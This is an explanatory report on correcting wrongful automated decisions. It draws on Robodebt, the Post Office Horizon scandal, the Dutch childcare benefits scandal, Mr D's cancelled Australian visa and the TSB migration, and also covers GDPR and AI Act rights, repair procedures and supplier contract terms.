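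Section 101B of Australia's *National Health Act 1953*, in the part on subsidised medicines, combines a deeming clause with a power of correction. The Minister, the Secretary of the department and the Chief Executive Medicare may each arrange for computer programs to take administrative action. The Chief Executive controls the programs that he or she arranges, and the Secretary controls the rest. The law treats the office-holder who made the arrangement as having taken the action. Under subsection (5), that office-holder may "make a decision in substitution" for the computer's decision if satisfied that the computer's decision is incorrect.

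The office-holder does not have to show that the program malfunctioned. This matters because a program can work correctly on a wrong record, as the benefits software did when it compared £1,400 with the limit. A note to the subsection refers to the part of the Act under which people can seek review of the substituted decision.

The power is still narrower than a claimant might hope. The office-holder "may" substitute a decision but has no duty to do so, and the section sets no deadline and gives nobody an express right to ask. The office-holder could also use the power to replace a mistaken approval with a refusal. Even so, an official acting under section 101B could not give a patient the common excuse that the computer's decision was final.

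### A visa the computer cancelled

Staff at Australia's Department of Home Affairs gave almost exactly that answer to a man whom the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) calls Mr D. The Ombudsman investigates complaints against federal agencies. Mr D lived in Australia with his wife and two children and had applied for a protection visa. A bridging visa let him stay and work while he waited for a final decision.

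The department refused the protection visa, and Mr D appealed to a tribunal. One division of the tribunal set the refusal aside and sent his case back to the department. Three months later, another division ruled on his wife's application and added that it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's case because the first division had already dealt with it.

The department recorded this second ruling's words about jurisdiction but left out the reason. An automated process therefore treated Mr D as someone who had never made a valid appeal, and in October 2023 it cancelled his bridging visa. His employer suspended him, and the family lost its only income.

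Staff had everything they needed to find the mistake. Both rulings were in the department's records, and Mr D's lawyer sent the ruling again when requesting a new bridging visa. The department told Mr D to apply for one. It rejected his first application on the false ground that he had no protection visa application awaiting a decision. It rejected the second because nobody had revoked the cancellation, although the department itself should have done so.

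Mr D and his wife also complained, explaining that they had no money. In one reply, staff said that "once a decision had been made on an application it cannot be reviewed". They also told him to stop making new complaints about the matter. The department granted his third application more than two months after the cancellation. The Ombudsman mentions no change in his circumstances that would explain the different result.

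The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, does not fully explain why staff failed to correct the error, and he recommends that the department find out. The replies suggest that part of the reason is that each person who dealt with Mr D checked whether his latest form was valid, given what the system showed, without asking whether the system was right. In *Righting Wrongful Detention*, a Commonwealth Ombudsman release about people whom the same department had wrongly detained, Mr Anderson describes a mindset that "places undue trust in historical decisions".

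Staff may also have been unsure what they could legally do. The Ombudsman calls the cancellation an unlawful decision, but the department's reply refers to an error that led to the visa "ceasing". If the regulations ended the visa only when an applicant had failed to appeal properly, and Mr D had appealed properly, then arguably his visa had never ended. On that view, staff only had to correct a false database entry and did not need a power to reopen a decision.

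The new visa let Mr D work again, but it did not correct everything. The department told him that it had corrected his visa status and trusted "that this resolves the matter". It did not apologise or mention its scheme for compensating people for defective administration. When the Ombudsman asked about compensation, the department replied that Mr D had not applied and that its website described the scheme. Mr Anderson thinks an agency that knows it alone caused the hardship should itself tell the person about the scheme. He later examined four agencies, including Home Affairs, and concluded in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Financial Remedies for Government wrongs* that the same problems were almost certainly more widespread.

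The department accepted all six of his recommendations. It agreed to apologise for the cancellation and the two rejections, tell Mr D how to claim, and handle any claim quickly. It also agreed to review how it records tribunal rulings, why the correction took so long and whether its safeguards for automated decisions are sufficient. Its agreement to review these problems is weak evidence that the next person in Mr D's position would get a quicker answer.

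### Horizon: liable for figures they could not change

Unlike Mr D, who did not have to pay for the department's mistake, thousands of sub-postmasters in Britain used their own money to cover shortfalls that may never have existed. Sub-postmasters run local post offices under contract with the state-owned Post Office. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu.

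A group of 555 of them sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser ruled on their contracts in March 2019 and on the software in December. The second judgment, the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6)* (2019), sets out who could see and change what.

At the end of each trading period, a sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock in the branch and typed the totals into Horizon, which compared them with its own figures. If the cash was £100 short, the sub-postmaster had to put £100 of their own money into the till. From 2005, they could instead "settle centrally" for shortfalls above £150, which meant paying the Post Office over time or having the money deducted from their pay. A sub-postmaster who neither made up the shortfall nor settled centrally could not open the branch for the next period.

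Sub-postmasters could not record in Horizon that they disputed a figure. A Fujitsu witness told the High Court that the designers had deliberately left out a dispute button. Yet the Post Office had argued at the earlier trial that a sub-postmaster who submitted the accounts had agreed to them. The judge rejected this argument, and later said that nobody can be criticised for "accepting" an entry they have no choice but to accept.

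Subpostmasters could not properly investigate a shortfall either. Horizon let them print transaction lists for only the previous 42 days, later 60, and the till roll for a single day in a busy branch could be extremely long. The judge found that the material Horizon gave them was not enough to diagnose the faults proved at the trial. Pamela Stubbs had helped to run her branch, and then run it herself, for more than two decades before unexplained shortfalls appeared. The High Court's judgment of March 2019 describes "numerous and concerted attempts" to work out how they had arisen. Some Post Office staff tried to get an explanation from Fujitsu, but the Post Office called none of them as witnesses.

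The Post Office itself depended on Fujitsu for a diagnosis. Only Fujitsu's audit data recorded which keys somebody had pressed in a branch, and Fujitsu charged for requests. Fujitsu could also insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and some insertions looked as though the sub-postmaster had made them. Fujitsu's witnesses at first denied this and accepted it only after Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, described doing it.

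Fujitsu staff used one of the most powerful forms of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or nearly once every working day. They did not necessarily alter accounts each time. Fujitsu needed remote access for support, and its witnesses said staff had used it for that. But nobody could check, because there were no logs of this access before 2009, and from then until July 2015 the logs recorded only when a user logged on and off.

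So the sub-postmasters had to pay for an error that only other people had the power to correct. The Post Office did correct accounts, issuing more than 100,000 "transaction corrections" in many of the years in dispute. These usually began with the Post Office's own comparisons, for instance between Horizon's records and the National Lottery's. A sub-postmaster whose loss did not show up in these comparisons had to persuade a helpline that the computer was wrong. As late as 2016, the Post Office decided not to investigate a set of incidents that its chief executive had initially wanted reviewed urgently.

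The judge concluded that, until 2017, there had been a material risk that Horizon had caused the shortfalls in branch accounts. He did not decide whether it had caused any particular claimant's loss. He found the version in use by 2019 much more reliable.

The Post Office also prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself for theft, fraud or false accounting, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. In *Hamilton and others v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered 42 convictions and quashed 39. It found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall on the unreliable Horizon system as a proven loss and had in effect left the defendants to prove that no loss had occurred. They could not do that without data that the Post Office had failed to obtain or disclose. The other three appeals failed because the prosecutions had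 not depended on Horizon's figures. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute.

Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reports that Williams put the number of people wrongly convicted at about 1,000 and found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they suffered. He was satisfied that senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, and he criticised the Post Office for treating people who sought compensation as adversaries. Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, reports that Williams's final report was still to come at the end of November 2026. Detectives had interviewed 12 suspects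 under caution, but prosecutors had not yet received files on which to base charges.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that about £1,731 million in compensation had been paid to more than 14,000 people by 30 September 2026. The schemes had by then settled 87% of the claims they had received. Most of the money has gone to people without convictions. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) shows that by far the largest share, £1,026 million, was for the Horizon Shortfall Scheme, which mainly serves sub-postmasters who paid to cover false losses. Lawyers' fees for running the schemes had reached £126.1 million by the end of June, excluding the claimants' own lawyers, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). Fujitsu's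 contribution was still in question in June, when a parliamentary committee urged the company to make an interim payment immediately, as Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports.

The compensation decisions have needed their own correction procedure. Many people accepted a fixed sum of £75,000, and some now believe their claims were worth more. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* describes a review, due to open in November 2026, in which they can write a short account of why the sum was too low for an independent assessor to consider. The scheme refused other people a fixed sum because of insufficient evidence, and they are also getting an independent review. Their review seems particularly necessary, since Horizon itself had prevented them from getting the evidence.

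### The right to contest and the right to an explanation

The sub-postmasters had to go to court to establish that they could dispute a figure. Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people an express right to contest a decision made by software alone under the contract or consent exception. A benefits office would usually rely on a statute instead, so a claimant's right to contest a decision would depend on that statute's safeguards.

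The article leaves much of the procedure unspecified. It does not require the organisation to suspend the decision or to give the case to someone new. The general deadline for responding to such a request is one month, which the organisation can extend by two more if the request is complex. A customer waiting for a phone contract could probably manage that wait, but a family whose income has stopped may not.

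To contest a decision, people also need to know how it was reached. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not use either to challenge the decision. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

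The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The benefits office could do this easily: "We recorded monthly earnings of £1,400. The limit is £1,000. If we had recorded £700, we would have continued your payments." The claimant could then see that the office had counted her payslip twice. This kind of explanation is harder to give for a model that combines hundreds of factors, since changing one may matter only if others change too. The explanation also needs to identify the source of the data. A sub-postmaster could understand that Horizon's total was higher than the cash in the till and still not know which transaction was false.

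Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that fall outside Article 22 because a human took a real part in them. It applies when a deployer bases a significant decision on the output of a high-risk system and the person affected believes that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those for public benefits and recruitment. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not apply if other EU law already gives the person this right. The Act's rules for high-risk benefits systems will not take effect until December 2027.

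Under Article 86, the claimant with the duplicate payslip could learn that the software had recommended ending her benefit because of earnings of £1,400, and that a reviewer had agreed. The article does not entitle her to a new decision. To get her £80 a week back, she would need an appeal under benefits law or an official with the power to replace the decision.

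## Repairing the same error across many cases

The claimant whose payslip the software counted twice may win back her £80 a week, but that does not correct the same error in anyone else's case. Suppose the faulty update causes this error and runs for six weeks before the office stops it. The office makes 60,000 decisions in that time. About 600 of them would have been wrong anyway, and the update causes another 1,200 wrong decisions.

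The workload figures for single corrections included a complaint from every wronged claimant, but in practice many don't complain. If one in ten appeals, the office learns of only 120 of the 1,200 extra errors. The other 1,080 claimants lose £80 a week each, or £86,400 a week in total.

Some people do not challenge an error because they do not understand the letter, and others because they assume that the office must be right. The Canberra Times opinion column *Robodebt defeat is great news for the quiet Australians* described thousands who never challenged their debts because they could not imagine that Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, would get things so badly wrong. Handling complaints one at a time can also hide a fault, because a reviewer corrects the case and closes the file, and nobody who could stop the service sees how many cases had the same error.

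### The order of a repair

The office should therefore look for the affected cases itself, in roughly this order.

1. Preserve the evidence. Before anyone changes anything, the office copies the software versions that ran during the six weeks, the data they used, the decisions, and a list of what it sent to whom. If technicians overwrite the faulty version first, nobody may be able to tell which cases it affected.
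2. Fix the fault and test the fix. The service can restart, under the conditions already described, while the repair continues.
3. Rerun all 60,000 cases through the corrected software, using the law and each claimant's circumstances on the date of the original decision. Computing time is cheap, so there is no reason to rerun only the refusals. About 1,200 results should change.
4. Check a sample by hand. Reviewers take 200 of the changed results and 400 of the refusals and reductions that did not change. This takes 150 hours, whereas reviewing all 9,000 refusals and reductions would take 2,250.
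5. Tell everyone whose result changed, without waiting for them to claim.
6. Pay what the office owes, with interest, into the account it already has on file.
7. Undo the later effects. The office cancels any debts and penalties that followed from the wrong decision, corrects credit records, and makes sure other agencies recalculate whatever they based on it.

The unchanged cases in the sample show whether the rerun missed anyone. Reviewers should expect about 600 of the 7,800 unchanged refusals and reductions to be wrong for ordinary reasons unrelated to the update, which would mean about 31 errors in 400 of them. If the rerun had caught only half of the people the update harmed, reviewers would find about 57, and the office would need to look for another form of the fault.

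A rerun works only if the office holds the right data. HMRC's repair, for instance, depended on bringing back the payroll check. If nobody has the right data, the office must either ask every affected person for evidence or abandon the decisions, as Australia eventually did in Robodebt.

### How income averaging produced debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records often covered a whole year. From July 2015 the Robodebt system divided the recorded earnings evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then claimed a benefit in the second half, when she earned nothing. Averaging gave her an income of A$500 every fortnight, so she seemed to have failed to report that amount while on the benefit. The Conversation's *Why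 robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

The system wrote to people about the discrepancy and asked them to explain it, often with payslips that were several years old. If they didn't, it treated the averages as their real income and raised a debt.

Deanna Amato's case shows how little a human officer added. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), she earned A$24,811 in the year to June 2012, or about A$950 a fortnight on average. She began full-time study in February 2012 and received a student benefit from late March, by which time she had probably cut her working hours. In 2017 Centrelink sent three letters to an address she had left three years earlier. The post office recorded the first as delivered, and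 the second came back.

In February 2018 a compliance officer phoned Ms Amato twice, left messages, and 53 minutes after the second call decided to use the averaged figures. Under the officer's instructions, the income she had reported at the time could be used only if she verified it in conversation. Centrelink could also add a penalty, and much of the process for taking debts out of tax refunds was automatic.

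The software calculated as intended, and a person approved the result. The policy was at fault, because an average is not evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight.

### The warnings and the power to stop

The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, first set out the idea in June 2014 without identifying any legal barrier. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* recounts that in November the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". In February 2015 ministers were told in a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later stated that no legal change was needed and that officials would assess income the same way as before.

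The royal commission found that Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed. Justice Beach quotes that finding at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

The tribunal that heard benefit appeals gave further warnings. By the end of May 2017 it had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions, according to Justice Murphy (2021) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. Each decision helped only the person who had appealed. The government could have accepted the tribunal's reasoning for everyone or asked a court to overrule it, but it did neither. Murphy thought either course could have avoided the hardship that followed.

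Ministers could have ended the scheme at any time. The Secretary of Human Services probably could have too, since section 6A placed the computer programs under a Secretary's control. In 2018 the Secretary raised concerns with the department's chief counsel about the scheme's lawfulness, but the scheme ran until November 2019.

### From one court case to refunds for everyone

The government conceded Ms Amato's case shortly before the hearing. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the government also accepted that the 10% penalty was unlawful. The court order of 27 November 2019 dealt only with her debt. Centrelink stopped relying on averaging alone, but the government did not announce refunds for everybody until 29 May 2020 and started paying them on 27 July.

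The government then moved quickly to correct the error. Murphy records that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. By the time the parties settled a class action in November 2020, the government had refunded A$707.9 million, or 94% of what it had collected. It also reduced unpaid debts to zero.

The government could move this fast because it checked only whether a debt had rested wholly or partly on averaging, without recalculating anything. Some of the people it refunded had probably been overpaid, and it was still arguing in court that it could keep money from anyone who really owed it. Repaying those people too seems reasonable, because the alternative was to make hundreds of thousands of others find old payslips.

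The class action also produced A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs, which the government paid in 2022. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class received nothing, mostly because Centrelink had calculated their debts from payslips and bank statements. Murphy considered their claims weak, but calculations based on payslips could also be unlawful. *The ghost of robodebt* (University of Sydney, 2025) describes a related method, income apportionment, which Centrelink used when payslips did not match its fortnightly periods. This method could unlawfully attribute earnings to days a person had not worked, and Centrelink did not stop using it until 2020. A search only for debts based on averaging would have missed these errors.

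When Murphy approved the settlement, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the class's lawyers had never seen. Two class members used them to try to reopen the settlement and allege misfeasance in public office. Misfeasance requires an official to have known, or been reckless about, both the unlawfulness of an act and the harm. The government settled again. In June 2026 Beach approved up to A$548.5 million more, made up of A$475 million for compensation, A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. A litigation funder receives A$35 million of the compensation. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether any official had committed misfeasance.

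The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names the two people it found had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials at Social Services as they prepared the Cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017. The commission referred neither of them to prosecutors. Mr Morrison was among the four people it cleared of corruption, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

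### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government took much longer to repair a comparable injustice, partly because it tried to assess each family's losses. Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax administration later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the administration used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these staff received no information about why an application had scored highly. One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality data.

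The model was only one way families came under suspicion. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency those parents used.

Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parents could prove paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. A proportionate correction would have reclaimed about €400. The tax administration held that parents who had not paid their full share were legally entitled to nothing, so it would have reclaimed all €10,000. It also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often on little evidence, and then refused them an ordinary instalment plan.

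The country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law for years. A less biased model would have selected different families, but they would still have faced the same rule. In October 2019 the court changed its position and held that the law did allow proportionate recovery. A parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, parliament, the tax administration and the judges in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned the following month.

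By then it had promised €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, whatever the parent had lost. The flat sum should have made payment fast, but the state first had to decide who was a victim, and €30,000 gave people good reason to apply and to contest a refusal. Nearly 70,000 parents came forward by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the recovery organisation had recognised more than 40,000 of them. It therefore had to examine tens of thousands of files that ended in no award.

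Many parents had lost far more than €30,000. They could ask for a full reassessment of every year of benefit, then apply to a separate commission for further damages, and object at several points. Staff had to reconstruct old files that were often incomplete. When the organisation missed its legal deadlines, parents could obtain penalty payments, which added to the cost without speeding up anyone's case.

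The harm had also spread well beyond the original debt. A family's other creditors could have taken the €30,000, so the state cancelled public debts and paid off many private ones. It later added schemes for children and former partners. The government set aside about €500 million for the repair in early 2020, but its later estimates were more than ten times that.

### Automatic repayment and individual assessment

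The two methods can be compared within a single scandal, Robodebt. The dates for the 2026 settlement come from Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October 2026.

| Payment | How the amount is set | What the person has to do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | The amount the government took | Usually nothing | 94% repaid within four months |
| First settlement | Interest on that amount for the time the government held it | Have current payment details on file | 2022 |
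| Second settlement, fixed payment | A$1,750 for most people who had repaid an unlawful debt, A$1,000 for others | Register; for A$1,000, also show some loss | October 2026 to March 2027 |
| Second settlement, individual assessment | The loss the person can show, with limits on some kinds | Register and supply evidence | From mid-2028 |

Automatic payments reach people who would never apply. The second settlement required registration, and only about 34% of the class had registered by March 2026. Late applications and readmissions helped bring the number to about 125,000, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. One objector told the court that many of the people affected were vulnerable and unlikely to realise they had to register. Beach accepted that some of them probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy, but he thought the settlement's greater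 complexity justified the requirement. Any compensation left over goes back to the government, which therefore gains if eligible people do not register.

However, a formula for automatic payments could not identify or measure harms such as psychiatric illness. Someone who lost A$500 and became seriously ill has suffered much more than the interest on A$500. Under the individual assessment, that person can receive up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, compensation for economic losses and, in some cases, aggravated damages with no upper limit. People whose close relative died can also claim if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

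The two methods work best together. The benefits office could pay all 1,200 people their arrears, interest and a small fixed sum straight away, and let anyone with larger losses claim more without giving back the first payment. If 60 people claimed more and each assessment took five hours, the assessments would take 300 hours. Assessing everyone individually would take 6,000 hours, which is all of the office's reviewers' time for 12 weeks.

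### Orders to delete a model

Sometimes the unlawful part of a system is the data used to build it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, dealt with such a case in 2021. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever that could group pictures by the faces in them. The company led users to believe that it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, but most users had it on by default and could not turn it off. Everalbum also took millions of faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology. Despite promising to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, it kept them.

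Everalbum settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC's order required it to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, the numerical face descriptions it had made without users' express consent, and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed even partly from users' photos. Deleting only the photos would have left the company with most of their commercial value, because a trained model keeps working without them.

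Such an order deters well but does little to repair the harm. Everalbum's users received no money. Deleting a model also does not reverse decisions already made with it. If a shop had used face recognition to ban the wrong person, the ban would have stayed in force until the shop reconsidered it.

Deletion can even hinder repair. If a benefits office immediately destroys an unlawfully trained model, it may no longer be able to work out which claimants the model affected. A regulator could let the office keep a sealed copy for that purpose and require its destruction when the repair is finished. A deletion order would have done nothing about Robodebt, which had no trained model to delete and whose averaging rule could have been quickly rewritten by anyone with the tax records.

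### Australia's unfinished reform

Australia has refunded most of the money it took but still has no general law on automated government decisions. The royal commission recommended a legal framework for these decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. In November 2023 the government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations, fully or in principle, as Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records.

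The Attorney-General's Department finished consulting on a framework in January 2025. In November 2026 it had still not announced when a draft would appear, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a report by the Vietnamese news agency Tin Tức TTXVN. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill in September 2026, which the House of Representatives was still considering. It would require agencies to tell people when an automated system had made a decision about them, explain the basis for the decision and guarantee a right to seek review.

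The same report covers *Computer Says No*, a study by the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation. The study criticises a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. The tool often underestimated their needs, and the staff who assessed them were not allowed to correct its results. The centre wants compulsory audits, a public register of automated systems and an independent body with power to investigate them.

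Those proposals address a weakness in the rights that the news agency attributes to Ms Chaney's bill. Notice, explanation and review mainly help people who challenge a decision, which in the invented office would leave 1,080 of the 1,200 people without a remedy. An audit could find the fault that harmed them, but the law would also need to require the office to search for everyone affected and repay them without waiting for a claim. Finland's duty to record errors is a partial step towards this.

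## Getting the powers from suppliers and testing that they work

To find everyone affected by the duplicate payslips, the benefits office starts by copying the software versions that ran during those six weeks. If it rents its model from a supplier, it may have no versions to copy. The supplier runs the model on its own servers, may have replaced it since, and may treat its records as confidential, but the office still has to give every claimant a lawful decision.

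Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that EU law is getting better at identifying which organisation owes a duty, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence to explain a decision. Companies that connect an AI service to their own systems often log the inputs and outputs but not the model version, settings, thresholds or retrieved documents. The benefits office might therefore have a record that it sent a claimant's file and received a recommendation to refuse, but be unable to tell whether the supplier had changed a threshold the night before.

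A court may hold the supplier liable too, as the job applicants suing Workday hope. But that would not give an employer the supplier's logs or the ability to switch anything off. The Post Office was in this position with Fujitsu, which supplied its Horizon system. An organisation usually has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, so that is when it should ask for what it needs.

### What to ask for in the contract

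| What the office needs | A possible term | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| A stop it can operate itself | The office can block the supplier's output at any hour, without the supplier's help or consent | Refusals keep going out while the office waits for a support desk |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of any change to the model, settings or thresholds, or same-day notice of an urgent security fix | Errors rise and nobody at the office knows what changed |
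| Access to records | The supplier records the version, settings and data behind each recommendation, and hands them over within two working days | The office cannot tell which claimants a faulty version affected |
| A return to an earlier version | The supplier can restore the previous version within four hours, and preserves older ones for reruns | The office has to stop the service completely or keep using the faulty version |
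| Help with repair | Named engineers help to find and rerun affected cases, at a price agreed in advance | The supplier sets its price when the office is desperate |
| A way to leave | The supplier hands over the data in a form other software can read, and keeps the service running for six months | The office keeps a bad service because it cannot manage without it |

The office should depend on the supplier as little as possible to stop machine-assisted decisions. It can keep control of the program that turns recommendations into decisions, and halt that program even if the supplier doesn't respond. It can also keep its own copy of everything it sends and receives. It probably cannot preserve the supplier's model or reconstruct its settings, so it needs the contract to cover both.

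A large supplier may offer a small office only standard terms. The office can then limit the product to fewer tasks, such as sorting incoming documents but not recommending refusals, or buy a less capable product that it can control. The supplier may also rent its model from another company, and it can then keep a promise to restore an earlier version only if its contract with that company allows it.

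### The AI Act's division of duties

Some of these terms will have counterparts in the EU's AI Act from December 2027. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. They must also cover maintenance, including software updates, and any changes to the system that the provider has already planned. Where relevant, they must explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

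Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. For most systems, the article does not list what to log, so a provider could arguably comply without recording every threshold that the office would need for a rerun.

Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control. The provider has a similar duty for the logs it controls. If the supplier hosts the system, the office may therefore hold no logs, and the Act gives it no general right to demand the supplier's. Six months is also a short time to keep logs that may be needed to repair wrong decisions. Australia began refunding Robodebt debts five years after the scheme started, and Finland's rules for automated decisions require records to be kept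 for at least five years.

Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and inform deployers where applicable. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem.

This duty is useful, but it covers the system and not the decisions already made with it. A provider could comply with Article 20 by fixing the double counting of payslips while 1,200 claimants remained unpaid. It could also comply by disabling its product overnight, which would leave the office to process 10,000 claims a week without it. The contract therefore needs to cover help with past cases, and the office needs its own fallback.

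### What TSB's chief information officer had to verify

A responsible person still has a duty to check the supplier even when the contract terms are good. Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB ran on its former owner Lloyds' computer systems. After the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new platform that SABIS, Sabadell's technology arm, would build and run. Mr Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS in Spain before he joined TSB.

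TSB made the move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data transferred correctly, but many customers could not use online, mobile or telephone banking, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it completely. Returning to Lloyds' platform was practically impossible, because there was only a very short time after the transfer to stop it from shutting down.

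Mr Abarca was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, said in its *Final Notice* (2023) that he therefore had to take reasonable steps to find out whether SABIS was ready to run the platform, though it did not expect him to test the platform personally. He also had to find out whether SABIS was properly managing its own 85 suppliers, none of which had a contract with TSB for this work.

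He had reasons to doubt both. TSB had already moved a few services, including its mobile app and cash machines, and all of them had had problems. In October 2017 a report by Mr Abarca and other executives found that testing had missed some defects and that recovery from incidents was too slow. That month the board also learned that TSB still could not understand the risks it faced from SABIS and SABIS's suppliers.

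On 5 April 2018, while some tests were still unfinished, SABIS wrote to Mr Abarca that it was confident the platform would be ready. The letter referred to confirmations from three of the four suppliers SABIS considered critical, and the fourth arrived five days later. SABIS had asked for these confirmations only on 4 April. According to the notice, they were partly statements of what the suppliers expected or intended, and most came with caveats about unfinished work.

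Mr Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' confirmations critically, and he did not ask for an updated letter before the board decided. He also did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the earlier problems. On 17 April he gave the board a written assurance with one paragraph on SABIS, which repeated SABIS's expectation that it would be ready and ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's 972 pages of papers did not include SABIS's letter.

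The authority set his fine at 15% of his annual income of £777,357, which came to £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had been dishonest or had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly. The Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority had already jointly fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022.

The authority fined Mr Abarca for how he had checked the supplier and what he then told the board, not simply because the system failed while he was in charge. The law firm Macfarlanes makes this point in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, and adds that the case leaves open whether a senior manager could be liable for failings by their staff. Mr Abarca also had more power over the outcome than most of the people in this report who took the blame for a machine. He had played a major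 part in postponing the move the previous autumn, so he could presumably have pressed for another delay. The fine therefore seems fair in principle, though no tribunal tested the findings because he settled.

A responsible person at a benefits office could use this example to decide what to ask a supplier. If the supplier says, "We are confident that we can restore the earlier version," it is making the same kind of statement as SABIS did. She should ask when the supplier last restored an earlier version, how long it took, who watched, and what went wrong.

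### Bauer's argument for a financial commitment

A supplier may also promise that its own experts will take over if its AI fails. Bauer argues that a client cannot tell from the finished work whether these experts exist. The better the AI, the less the experts practise and the more their skill declines unnoticed. Certificates and impressive reports don't help, because generative AI lets a supplier without experts produce them almost as cheaply as one with experts. He concludes that a supplier can prove its human fallback is real only by promising to pay if the work fails. This promise costs far more for a supplier without experts, because it has nobody to rescue failures.

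The promised payment must be large enough to compensate the client on average, even though the client will not always be able to prove that the work failed. The supplier must have the money to pay it, and a court must be willing to enforce the promise.

If a failure would cost the benefits office £100,000 and the office could prove half of all failures, the supplier must promise to pay at least £200,000 for each proven failure to meet the first condition. If the supplier checks its work with the same underlying AI model that produced it, the check will tend to miss the same errors, and fewer failures will be found. If the office could then prove only 40% of failures, the promise must rise to at least £250,000, and the court would have to enforce a payment of two and a half times the actual loss.

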